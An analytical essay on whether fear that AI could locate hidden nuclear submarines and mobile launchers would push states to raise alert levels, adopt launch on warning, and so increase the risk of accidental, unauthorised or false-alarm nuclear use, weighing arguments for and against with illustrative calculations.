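# How fear of AI-enabled detection of submarines and mobile missiles could raise nuclear alert levels and the risk of unintended nuclear use

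## Hidden nuclear forces, alert levels and the routes to unintended use

Nuclear-armed states hide part of their arsenals so that an enemy cannot destroy everything in one attack. Submarines armed with nuclear ballistic missiles patrol the open ocean. Mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles, drive out into the countryside or wait in tunnels. Both survive mainly because the enemy does not know where they are. Artificial intelligence could weaken that protection by searching satellite images, radar returns and underwater sound faster than human analysts can. Specialists disagree about how much it can do so, but a government that merely believes a rival can find its hidden weapons may put them on higher alert in a crisis, which makes them easier to use by mistake.

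### Why a force that survives can deter

A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy so much of an enemy's nuclear force that the enemy cannot retaliate effectively. A state's second-strike force consists of the weapons it expects to survive such an attack and use to retaliate. The logic of deterrence is that a leader who expects even a few warheads to hit the country's largest cities has little to gain from attacking, however many enemy missiles the attack destroys. The defender can therefore lose most of its weapons and still deter, as long as no attacker is confident of destroying nearly all of them. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), write that the wish for a secure second strike is perhaps the most important reason states modernise their arsenals.

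Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, ten survive. If each launcher's survival is independent of the others', the chance that none survives is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 3 in 100,000. The assumption of independence is weak, because a new detection method would probably expose many launchers at once. Some forces are also far more concentrated. The United Kingdom normally has one missile submarine at sea, so destroying it would eliminate every British warhead that is not in port or in storage.

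Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by using nuclear weapons first. It tends to hold when both sides' forces can survive an attack, because whichever side strikes first would still face retaliation. It weakens when one government thinks it must fire its weapons or lose them, and it weakens for the rival too, because the rival can infer that pressure.

States protect their weapons in four main ways, and only two of them rely on hiding.

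- **Silos** are hardened underground shafts whose positions everyone knows. They survive through strength and number. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, judges US silos highly survivable against everything except multiple strikes by high-yield warheads. The United States has 400 silo missiles with one warhead each, so an attacker would have to spend at least 400 warheads, and probably many more, to remove 400.
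- **Bombers** survive by leaving their bases in time. According to the Heritage Foundation's *America’s Strategic Deterrent*, the US Air Force kept nuclear bombers on constant runway alert in the Cold War and has since taken them off it, though they remain available in a crisis. They need hours to reach a target.
- **Missile submarines** survive because the ocean is large and opaque. In port they are easy targets.
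- **Mobile launchers** survive by moving and by sheltering where satellites cannot see them. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, consider it impossible even for a large nuclear power to stop China retaliating with at least some missiles, because the launchers sit in tunnels spread across vast mountain ranges. For the same reason they think China can retaliate credibly without keeping missiles on alert in peacetime.

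### What an alert level consists of

A state's alert level is how quickly it could use its nuclear forces. Raising it involves several separate changes, and a government can make some without the others. The changes affect the weapons in different ways.

Two of the possible responses to fear of detection make weapons harder to destroy. A navy can send more missile submarines to sea, and an army or rocket force can order dispersal, which means moving launchers (or bombers) out of their bases. Neither requires leaders to decide faster, and if anything both give them more time, since a leader who trusts the dispersed force to survive can ride out an attack, which means waiting until it has landed before deciding whether to retaliate.

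A state that adopts launch on warning plans to fire after its sensors report incoming missiles and before any warhead has exploded. The policy saves missiles from destruction only by using them, and it leaves leaders minutes to decide. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), US infrared satellites look for the heat of a rocket launch while ground radars track missiles in flight, and the system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat. China appears to be building a similar system. Kristensen and Korda cite a Pentagon assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes.

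Pre-delegation, which gives commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, also shortens the path to use. It lets a state retaliate if its leaders are killed or cut off in the opening minutes of an attack, but it does nothing to keep a submarine hidden or a launcher intact. Peacetime rules mostly keep the decision with very few people. Sources disagree on whether Russia's president can decide alone. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) says the defence minister or the chief of the general staff must countersign the president's order, while a 2025 SIPRI paper on military AI and nuclear escalation by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer classes Russia with the United States and France as states where the leader decides alone.

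Fitting warheads to missiles and recalling crews are harder to classify, because both make a launch quicker but can also help protect the weapons. A mobile launcher that disperses without its warhead has little value as a deterrent, and a submarine cannot collect warheads in mid-ocean. For a state that normally stores warheads separately, protecting its weapons may therefore also mean making them quicker to launch. Recalling crews serves either purpose, depending on whether their next task is to move the weapons or to fire them.

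A Chinese exercise in November 2021 shows how the two purposes can conflict. Kristensen and colleagues recount, from Chinese and American reports, that exercise controllers told a launch battalion an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot, before the strike arrived. The reports do not specify whether the battalion had a nuclear or a conventional role, so the episode is thin evidence about Chinese nuclear policy. It does show that a unit with five minutes' warning could use the time either to try to save its missile or to launch it.

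China also offers the best public description of an alert as a sequence. Analysts cited by Kristensen and colleagues describe six stages, starting from the day-to-day condition. In the second, missile bases speed up launch preparations and tighten security. They then go to maximum readiness, along with their air defences. In the fourth, designated base commanders receive authority to launch, but only once a formal order arrives from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, so this falls short of pre-delegation. A preparatory order then sends mobile units to their launch sites with precise timings, and finally a formal order authorises use. Apart from the extra security and air defence, nearly all of these steps shorten the time to launch. Most of the missiles' protection comes from tunnels, which are already in place before the sequence starts.

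Raising alert levels can also be meant to deter an attack. In a report to the April 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chinese government stated that it raises its alert status when the country is under nuclear threat, "thereby deterring the enemy" from using nuclear weapons. Because a higher alert also prepares forces for use, a rival cannot easily tell whether it is meant as a signal or as preparation.

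### What the nine states keep ready in peacetime

The table gives the January 2026 estimates of Kristensen and Korda, with notes on readiness drawn mainly from the same chapter.

| State | Deployed warheads | Stored warheads | Kept ready in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | About 1,370 warheads on silo and submarine missiles; bombers off alert |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | About 1,596 warheads on long-range missiles; those in silos and on submarines can launch within minutes |
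| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | At least one submarine always at sea, with about 40 warheads |
| France | 280 | 10 | Some submarine missiles on high alert |
| China | 34 | 586 | Nearly all warheads apart from their launchers; perhaps a few on submarines or with exercising missile units |
| India | 12 | 178 | Perhaps one submarine that occasionally carries warheads |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | Warheads apart from launchers |
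| North Korea | 0 | 60 | Little reliable information |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | Warheads probably apart from launchers |

"Deployed" is a wider category than "on alert". It covers warheads on missiles and those at bases with operational forces, such as bombs stored at a bomber base. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 of the 4,012 deployed warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. In Britain, for example, 120 warheads count as deployed, but only the 40 or so on the patrolling submarine are at sea.

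The small numbers in the table are the least certain. The figure of 34 for China rests partly on what US officials have told the researchers privately. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the Federation of American Scientists' running tally, lists zero deployed warheads for India and mentions the occasional submarine only in a footnote. The same researchers produce both tallies, so the broad agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

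Russia and the United States already keep much of their nuclear force at the highest alert levels, for reasons that date from the Cold War, and both can launch on warning. Russia's published policy of 2024 lists "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against it or its allies among the conditions for nuclear use. Observers disagree most about China's posture. Gebara (2026), in written testimony to the US Congress, referred to a Chinese "policy shift" toward launch on warning. Kristensen and colleagues, who are more cautious, argue that new silos, early-warning satellites and rapid-launch drills would fit such a shift, but would fit equally well a plan to disperse in a crisis and fire quickly if necessary, without firing on warning. The present evidence does not settle the question. However, a state that stores its warheads separately must take many more steps to reach high alert in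 a crisis than one whose missiles can launch within minutes, and outsiders will have more steps to see and misread.

### How weapons come into use without anyone intending it

Unintended use means nuclear use that national leaders did not order, or that they ordered because they falsely believed an attack was under way. It can happen in three ways, and a higher alert level raises the risk of some more than others.

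In a technical accident, a fault, fire or mishandling sets off a warhead or launches a missile without anyone deciding to use it. The risk grows with the number of armed weapons and how often crews move them, so fitting warheads to missiles and sending launchers out on the roads both increase it, even when the purpose is to protect the weapons.

In an unauthorised launch, someone with access to a weapon fires it without a valid order. Codes, two-person rules and central storage of warheads make this harder, but a higher alert level can weaken these safeguards by giving complete weapons to more units, farther from their headquarters. Pre-delegation blurs this category, because a commander who misjudges the situation and fires under authority given in advance has broken no rule, even though the leadership did not order the launch.

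In a launch on a false alarm, sensors or analysts report an attack when there is none, the leadership believes the report, and it gives a valid order through the proper channels. False alarms have occurred repeatedly, and armed forces plan for them. Hayes (2026), summarising a US Strategic Command instruction on missile warning, lists procedures for avoiding errors and for managing those that still occur. Launch on warning makes this route much more dangerous, because a government that rides out an attack before responding would see no explosions and have no reason to retaliate. Chernavskikh and Palayer, writing for SIPRI, similarly argue that states which store warheads separately or have no launch-on-warning policy take longer to launch and so run less risk of escalating through a miscalculation.

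The same fears can also lead to deliberate first use under pressure, which is distinct from unintended use. The leader knows that no missile is in the air but believes that an enemy attack is close, or that conventional strikes are gradually destroying the second-strike force, and desperately decides to fire while there are still weapons left. Better warning sensors would not prevent that decision. The distinction is thin, however. Use is unintended if the leader wrongly believes that an attack has begun, but deliberate if the leader wrongly believes that one will begin within the hour, and in a crisis the same leader might move from one belief to the other in minutes.

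The argument that AI-enabled detection raises the risk of unintended use can now be put as a chain.

1. **Perceived threat.** A government comes to believe, rightly or wrongly, that a rival can find its submarines or mobile launchers well enough to attempt a disarming strike.
2. **Higher alert.** In a crisis, or in advance of one, it changes how it keeps its forces.
3. **Greater chance of unintended use.** The changes widen one or more of the three routes.

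Each link in this chain can fail. The government may trust its concealment, build more weapons instead of readying the ones it has, or raise its alert level in ways that add very little risk. The danger depends mostly on which changes it makes at the second step. Putting submarines to sea and scattering launchers makes an accident somewhat more likely but eases the pressure to fire early. Adopting launch on warning exposes the state to every false alarm its sensors produce. Fear of detection in particular may push a government toward launch on warning, the riskier option, because dispersal loses much of its appeal if the government thinks the enemy can follow its launchers into the field.

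## The case that fear of detection will push states to higher alert

In May and June 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held three workshops with nuclear specialists and AI researchers on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. Geist and Lohn (2018) drew on the workshops in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* to make an argument that later writers often return to. They accepted that AI might never locate every enemy launcher, partly because of a lack of data, but wrote that the tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing".

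They also thought a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. In an attack on mobile launchers, for example, even an attacker with good AI would have to base its weapons close by, because a launcher can drive away while a missile is in flight. The chance to hit all the launchers would last only minutes, so an attacker who saw it would feel pressed to take it. A defender who saw the weapons gathering near its borders might conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them.

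Geist and Lohn say less about alert levels. The workshop participants they call "Alarmists" expected a frightened state either to strike first or to build a bigger arsenal, neither of which is a higher alert level. Their one example involving alert is Russia, whose leaders they describe as turning toward launching during an attack partly because they worried about their mobile missiles.

### How later writers reach the higher alert

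Gottemoeller (2021), formerly the chief US negotiator of the New START arms treaty and then deputy secretary general of NATO, argued in *The Standstill Conundrum* that submarines and mobile launchers would come under the same pressure as silo missiles if they could no longer hide. The United States and Russia keep silo missiles ready to fire once an attack is under way because an enemy knows where to aim. Hidden missiles have not needed that readiness, but without concealment, submarines, mobile launchers and silos "would have to stand on high alert". Gottemoeller expected the major powers to reach this point at about the same time, in 20 or 25 years, with risky imbalances along the way as one state or another pulled ahead.

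The analogy has merit, but "would have to" is too strong, because exposure makes high alert more attractive without forcing any state to adopt it. China has hundreds of silos in plain view and still stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. A located submarine also differs from a silo because the enemy still needs a weapon within reach of it.

By 2026 some writers were treating submarines and mobile missiles as already exposed. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, lists submarines and many missiles among the moving targets that AI, together with drones, space sensors and hacked phones, can now track and destroy. Bracken compares this to American car insurers' phone apps, which combine location, speed and braking data to learn how a customer habitually drives, well enough to tell a parent from a teenager. Missile units also have habits, but the comparison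 somewhat overstates what the technology can do, because drivers install the app themselves in return for a discount. Gottemoeller had long doubted that anyone could make the seas transparent, and began to question that doubt only when quantum sensors started to leave the laboratory.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out both the dangers of AI-enabled detection and reasons to discount them. The dangers include drones that watch mobile launchers for long periods, software that merges many sources of data in near real time, and seabed sensors in narrow passages such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A state that lost confidence in its second-strike force could feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. Horowitz also connects AI to launch on warning and pre-delegation, but through a separate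 concern that AI will speed up conventional war until a country could lose before its leaders had time for a reasoned decision. A government could easily face both problems at once, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Two recent works do link detection directly to higher alert, but only briefly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes a race to build AI that matches human experts at everything, asserts in a couple of sentences that nuclear powers would find themselves "inching towards hair-trigger alert" and would have to take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously. It cites Geist and Lohn for the point about perception. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) says in one sentence of its conclusion that if major powers merely come to believe AI research may weaken their deterrents, they will have reason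 to shorten decision times and rely more on launch on warning. The literature therefore argues at some length that AI could make states feel exposed, but mostly assumes that those states will then raise their alert levels.

### Why the fear can outrun the facts

A navy that had learned to follow enemy missile submarines would keep quiet about it, because announcing it would prompt the other side to work on countermeasures. If the navy had tried and failed, it might be glad to let its rival worry. It would deny having the ability in either case, so the rival could learn nothing from a denial.

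A government also learns little from experience at sea about whether its submarines can still hide. Suppose it puts the chance that they can't at 20%, and then fifty patrols go by without incident. A rival able to track the submarines would have done so silently, so fifty quiet patrols were equally likely whether or not the rival could track them. The estimate should therefore still be 20%. A crew might notice an enemy submarine following it, but it would have no way to notice a program analyzing sound recordings on another continent.

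Outside experts also disagree about whether AI could find and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. At one RAND workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that it could. A second group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed because the hiding side could learn to fool the software. These groups had the same information and still disagreed, so a defence ministry guessing at another state's secret capabilities is unlikely to do better.

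None of this proves governments will lean toward fear, since doubt can also produce complacency. Horowitz's account of how people misjudge new technology allows for both. In an early "hype" period, people think the technology works better than it does, and later, once it has improved, they may trust it too little. Horowitz is writing mainly about how militaries judge their own systems, but they could plausibly misjudge a rival's in the same way. That pattern would fit the view at the RAND workshops that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes something new possible, when nobody yet knows its limits.

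The better reason to expect fear is that military planners prepare for dangers they cannot confirm. Gottemoeller concedes that a disarming strike would be extraordinarily hard to carry out, and that the United States has never known how real the danger to its own high-readiness missiles was, yet it prepared for that danger for almost 70 years. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 studies by Chinese military researchers, which found that they already write about American AI in a similar way. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) likewise says that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape nuclear relations between China and the United States, more than deliberate design does.

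### When a search looks like the start of an attack

In a crisis, the rival's conduct adds to the doubt. The American political scientist Barry Posen described this problem in the 1980s, using the example of a conventional war in Europe. NATO navies would have wanted to keep Soviet attack submarines away from Atlantic shipping, and one way to do that was to hunt them in their home waters in the far north, where Soviet missile submarines also sheltered. Even if NATO did not intend to attack the Soviet deterrent, leaders in Moscow would have seen their second-strike force shrink and would have had to guess why. Posen called this inadvertent escalation, in which conventional operations threaten an enemy's nuclear forces although nobody has decided to threaten them.

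AI-enabled surveillance could lead to the same mistake before any shooting starts. Drones or satellites searching for conventional missiles will also detect nuclear ones, especially where both travel on similar vehicles. Geist and Lohn describe a version of this problem involving third parties. The United States would like to be able to track a minor nuclear power's mobile launchers, and Russia and China fear that the technology will eventually threaten theirs. Geist and Lohn point out that even if a state does not intend to use such an ability, its adversary cannot be sure of that.

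The timing of searches adds to the danger. A government that fears a rival's launchers are about to fire will search for them hardest during a crisis, but so will a government planning a disarming strike. The rival cannot tell from the search whether a strike is coming. This is the most carefully argued part of the case, and it does not depend on the search succeeding or on either side being foolish.

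### A research lead that nobody can see

Until recently, writers on this subject expected detection to improve gradually, giving the side hiding its forces time to respond. A newer argument is that a lead in AI could make detection improve suddenly, because AI would do the research.

*AI and International Security*, by Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues at OpenAI (2026), offers a thought experiment in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues say no one can yet project the real one. OpenAI also has a business interest in the idea that AI will transform science. But navies build submarines to serve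 for decades, so even a much smaller acceleration would upset their plans.

Pimpale argues that disarming strikes have been out of reach chiefly because everything they require is too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A state with a big lead in AI could then afford dense networks of radar satellites to search for launchers and the wakes of submarines, along with underwater drones to follow any submarines the satellites found. A state without such a lead could not build new launchers and submarines fast enough to keep up.

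Pimpale's figures support a large saving more clearly than a tenfold one. In the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development took 28% to 48% of spending, and sales and administration another 21% or 22%. If AI eliminated all of those costs, 31% to 51% of spending would remain, making hardware two to three times cheaper. A tenfold saving depends on AI also eliminating most of the manufacturing cost. Pimpale expects much of it to go, and may be right, because the prices of bought-in parts also include research costs. For example, a device that satellites use to orient themselves can sell for over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

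The two versions of the argument differ in how much warning rivals would get. A satellite constellation large enough to cover the oceans would take years to launch, and rivals could watch the launches and respond with more missiles or better hiding. A software advance could give them much less warning. Pruet and colleagues note that a rival may find it essentially impossible to see, from outside, an advance made inside a small datacenter. If the advance were a better way of picking out a submarine's trace in data that existing sensors already collect, nothing new would appear in the sea or in orbit, and a hidden fleet might be exposed within a month.

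Pruet and colleagues argue that a state has less reason to act rashly when it thinks it has time to respond to a rival's AI, and that preventive war starts to look attractive when it fears the rival may soon gain an advantage. They do not discuss alert levels, but their reasoning applies to raising them at least as well as to war, because a higher alert is a far smaller step. It is also quick, since launchers can leave their garrisons in hours, while new submarines take a decade or more to arrive.

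### Forty launchers

A simple calculation shows the reasoning that most of these writers leave out. Suppose a state has 40 mobile launchers with one missile each, and believes it must be able to retaliate with 10 missiles to deter its rival. After an attack, 36 launchers would survive if the rival's new tracking system doesn't work, but only 2 if it does. The state's generals think there is a 20% chance that it works.

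The average number of survivors is 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 2, or about 29, nearly three times the 10 the state needs. The average would stay above 10 until the chance that tracking works passed 76%. But an attack would leave either 36 launchers or 2, with a 20% chance that it leaves 2 and the state loses its deterrent.

The risk comes from the launchers all surviving or being destroyed together. If each had the same 73% chance of surviving independently of the others, the chance of fewer than 10 surviving would be under one in a billion.

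The next table compares what the state might do. All the figures are made up for illustration.

| What the state does | Missiles left to retaliate if tracking fails | Missiles left to retaliate if tracking works | Chance of having fewer than 10 after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 2 | 20% |
| Builds up to 200 launchers | 180 | 10 | None |
| Disperses, and the tracking cannot keep up | 38 | 12 | None |
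| Disperses, and the tracking can keep up | 38 | 5 | 20% |
| Launches on warning | About 30 | About 30 | Depends on the sensors and on how fast leaders decide |

Building more launchers would work, but only 1 in 20 survives in the bad case, so the state would need five times as many, and it cannot build them during a crisis. It can disperse its existing launchers immediately and bring them back later. If dispersal raises the number of survivors in the bad case from 2 to 12, the state can ride out an attack whether or not the adversary can track its launchers. A sensible government would therefore try dispersal first.

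Scattering the launchers is no longer enough if the government believes the enemy can track them in the field. Scattering then raises the bad case only to 5, and the chance is again one in five. The remaining option is launch on warning, which works equally well whether or not the enemy knows where the missiles are. A state with no warning satellites or radars cannot launch on warning and might pre-delegate launch authority instead.

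The 80% chance that the rival's tracking would fail offers the defender limited reassurance, because the 20% chance that it would work reflects the defender's own ignorance. The rival knows a good deal more about its system and would consider an attack mainly if the system works. If it also saw an 80% chance of failure, it would be mad to attack, since failure would leave 36 missiles to retaliate. Even a rival with a working system could not be certain of success, because no one can rehearse the destruction of 40 launchers at once. That doubt may well hold it back, but the defender would still have to rely on the rival's caution.

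The calculation also leaves out how likely the rival is to attack, and the one-in-five chance applies only if it does. If leaders put the likelihood of an attack in this crisis at 1 in 100, their chance of being attacked and losing their deterrent is 1 in 500. If they consider a mistaken launch equally bad, launch on warning makes sense only while the chance of firing on a false alarm in the same crisis is below 1 in 500. Leaders could reasonably object that a visible weakness makes an attack more likely. Still, the case for danger assumes that frightened leaders either focus on the one-in-five chance and do not compare these two risks, or compare them but trust their sensors too much. Neither is far-fetched, but the writers who predict a turn to launch on warning do not argue for either.

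### How each side's alert can raise the other's

The rival's satellite images show 40 launchers leaving their garrisons, and perhaps convoys carrying warheads out to meet them. The dispersing state is protecting its missiles, but a state about to strike first would also move them out. The rival can prudently step up its search for the launchers, move strike weapons closer in case it needs them, and raise its own alert level. The dispersing state takes each of these steps as evidence that its original fear was justified. It then goes further, perhaps to launch on warning, and the rival sees that too.

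Geist and Lohn warn of such a "vicious cycle of distrust", though they are writing about weapons based near an opponent's launchers and do not trace the cycle through changes in alert levels. Better surveillance may speed up the cycle. Gottemoeller notes that commercial satellite networks can already image the same spot several times a day, so each side would learn of the other's moves within hours and have less time to work out what they meant.

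Whether such a cycle keeps escalating or levels off depends on how strongly each side responds. If each government answers the other's rise in alert with one half as large, a one-step rise by the first state leads to half a step by the second, another quarter step by the first, and so on. The first state ends up a third of a step above the level it intended, and the second two-thirds of a step above where it began. These increases would be little more than a nuisance. If each state instead matches the other's rises in full, nothing in the process stops the climb until both reach the highest alert level. The pessimistic case assumes responses near the stronger end but includes no estimate of their strength.

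At the highest alert level, both states plan to launch on warning, so each is exposed to the other's mistakes as well as its own. If one state launches in response to a false alarm, the other's sensors will detect a real attack.

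## Two opposing cases: forces can stay hidden, and readiness can prevent war

A state that trusts that its forces can stay hidden has little reason to raise its alert level, however good its rival's satellites and software become. Some specialists think most nuclear states can keep that trust, because a disarming strike would still have to find and destroy nearly all of their forces at once. Others defend higher alert, arguing that an enemy is less likely to attack a force that is ready. Both groups doubt that fear of detection has to end badly, but the first would advise a worried government to buy decoys without raising its alert level, while the second would advise it to move its launchers out where the enemy can see them.

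### Finding nearly everything at once

Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each of ten missile submarines at sea. If each boat's fate is independent of the others', the chance of sinking all ten is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. At least one boat would survive roughly two times in three. The attacker would need a 99% chance against each boat to be 90% sure of sinking the whole fleet, and a 99.9% chance against each to be 99% sure.

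Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, based their case on this requirement in a March 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so if even one escaped, the attacker probably couldn't achieve a meaningful victory. The attacker would also have to hit the mobile launchers and silos at about the same time. Even with a 99% chance of destroying each of 40 launchers, it would have only a 67% chance of destroying them all, and a 23% chance of destroying both the launchers and the ten submarines.

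A launcher that has been found can also move before a weapon arrives, as Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. In a RAND model that Geist and Lohn report, destroying one launcher takes three 475-kiloton warheads, fired from a submarine ten minutes' flight away, or five 100-kiloton ones. Destroying forty launchers would take 120 of the larger warheads. Accurate cruise missiles fired from close by would cut the number to one or two per launcher, but the attacker would first have to move them there.

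Lalwani asks listeners to imagine an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe the claim and then risk American cities on an attack that nobody had ever tried.

### How many survivors an attacker could accept

How reassuring these figures are depends on how many enemy weapons an attacker would accept leaving intact. Most academic theorists think that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be too many. American policy has long followed a different view, called damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy treats the choice between these views as political, because technical facts cannot settle how much damage a government would accept.

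The attacker's odds change a good deal with the answer. An attacker with a 35% chance of sinking all ten submarines has a 74% chance of leaving at most one and a 93% chance of leaving at most two.

Missile defences could ease the requirement further by stopping some of the missiles that surviving forces fire. Lalwani expects American defences to stop a single intercontinental missile but to do far worse against a barrage, which a surviving submarine could launch. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The need to destroy everything at once therefore protects a large arsenal much better than a small one.

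### When one discovery finds every boat

The 35% figure also assumes that detections are independent, which is as doubtful for submarines as for mobile launchers. Boats of the same class share a hull design, a sound signature and often a home port, so a method that finds one may well find the others.

The chance of sinking all ten boats can rise sharply even if the average chance of sinking each one stays at 90%. If the attacker's method is equally likely to have a 99% or an 81% chance against each boat, the chance of sinking all ten rises from 35% to 51%. If the method finds either every boat or none, the chance of sinking all ten is 90%. An attacker that had secretly followed the fleet for a year would also have a fair idea of which kind of method it had.

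Winter-Levy accepts that such windows can open. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. These weaknesses affected much of the fleet at once, but Winter-Levy thinks the US never came close to being able to carry out a disarming strike. Winter-Levy adds that even after a sudden advance in AI, an attacker would need time to test the new method, rewrite its plans and prepare thousands of steps without alarming the other side. This is a good reason to expect delay, but the defender can't see how much of that work its rival has already done.

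Having different kinds of nuclear forces is better protection against a shared weakness. A new way of hearing submarines doesn't help find a missile truck in a tunnel, so a state with both submarines and mobile missiles loses its deterrent only if both can be found. Russia and China have both, but Britain has only submarines, with one normally on patrol. Variety would help less if, as Pimpale fears, a single large lead in AI research produced cheap ways to find both submarines and mobile launchers.

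### Deceiving the search

One of the two groups of sceptics at RAND's 2017 workshops, which Geist and Lohn call "Complacents", doubted that AI could distinguish real launchers from decoys even by 2040, partly because the problem was too complex and partly because the data would be too poor. Progress in AI has since undermined their doubts about what it could learn to do, but their concern about data has held up better, because no software can recover a launcher that no sensor recorded.

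"Subversionists" expected the hiding side to trick the software. That side could plant false examples in the data the software learns from, or change what the sensors pick up in ways a human would hardly notice but that would alter the software's answer. Changing what the sensors pick up doesn't require access to the enemy's system. A state confident in such tricks could trust its second-strike force again. Geist and Lohn also warned that an attacker might become just as confident that it could fool its victim's warning system.

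Geist, whose paper with Lohn did much to spread the fear of detection, later argued at length for concealment in the book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Lin (2025) reviews the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer* and explains its two main objections to the idea of an all-seeing military. One is that some reports will be false, and an analyst needs a theory, drawn from something other than the reports, to decide which ones to ignore.

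The other objection comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Each new sensor reading rules out some possible layouts of the battlefield, but the computer must reconcile it with all the other readings. In the worst case, the work grows faster than anyone can add computers, so calculating a launcher's position could take too long for the result to be useful.

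Lin, who admires the book, points out two gaps in that argument. The result applies to the worst case, and real searches may be easier. Approximate answers can also take far less work than exact ones. The second gap looks serious here, because an attacker using nuclear warheads only needs to locate a target to within the warhead's destructive radius. Winter-Levy broadly shares Geist's conclusion but also hesitates to call the problem unsolvable.

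Geist's claim about deception is more persuasive. Karadeniz's (2025) review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty* describes the book's "fog-of-war machines," which combine fake radio signals, doctored images and physical objects to confuse AI classifiers. Geist thinks the techniques that might find a submarine are also the best ones for hiding it. The defender has an advantage in developing these techniques because it can test each one on its own launchers and submarines, while the attacker has to guess what they are.

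Many of these countermeasures can be cheap. Lalwani and Winter-Levy mention netting over roads, dummy vehicles, short drives at night or under cloud, and an underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine. If each of 40 launchers had four convincing dummies, an attacker would face 200 targets and, at three warheads per target, would need 600 warheads instead of 120.

A countermeasure can preserve deterrence and still make a crisis more dangerous. Lin cites missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. States developed them when missile defences threatened to stop single warheads, and they did help missiles get through. But as Geist and Lohn note, Western strategists consider large silo missiles of this type destabilising, because they are ideal for a first strike and vulnerable to attack. Blinding a rival's satellites would also hide launchers very well, but if it happened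 in a crisis, the rival could easily think an attack had begun.

### Leaders who dislike losing control

Horowitz also doubts many predictions of nuclear danger from AI because they require leaders and armed forces to act against their own habits. Leaders avoid limiting their own options, and armed forces want reliable weapons that they fully control. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, for example, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

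Horowitz's argument is about giving tasks to AI, so it covers only some of the ways to raise an alert level. A leader who hates losing control will resist pre-delegation and automatic launch, but may not object to dispersal, or to launch on warning, which leaves the decision with the leader. Horowitz also expects states to take fewer risks the more they trust their second-strike forces, and names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted to automate. The argument is therefore least reassuring about the states with the most reason to feel vulnerable.

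Winter-Levy similarly concedes that a state worried about detection might drive its launchers faster, cut radio contact or give launch authority to lower-level commanders, all of which make an accident more likely. The argument that forces can stay hidden therefore gives good reason to think deterrence will survive, but weaker reason to think alert levels will stay low.

### Why readiness might prevent a war

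The argument for readiness is that dispersing missiles makes a first strike less tempting. Ten warheads might destroy forty launchers parked in five garrisons. Once the launchers scatter, the attacker needs 120 warheads at RAND's rate of three per launcher, even if it knows where every launcher is when it fires. A rival loses its chance of an easy victory, and the dispersed state can ride out an attack.

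Readiness to fire quickly also has a theoretical defence. Geist and Lohn distinguish crisis stability from first-strike stability, which exists when no state can launch a surprise attack without fear of a devastating reply. The threat of overwhelming, automatic retaliation serves first-strike stability best. In a crisis, though, governments move their forces to send signals and can easily misread each other, which makes automatic retaliation very dangerous. The readiness that best deters a surprise attack in quiet times is therefore a poor choice during a confrontation, when a frightened government is most likely to want it.

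Another argument is that an alert shows resolve. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, trace it to the American economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined two mountaineers roped together. One can't credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but can win an argument by stepping closer to the edge, where either might slip. Putting nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert works the same way. Both sides know that neither wants war, and the side less willing to risk it backs down.

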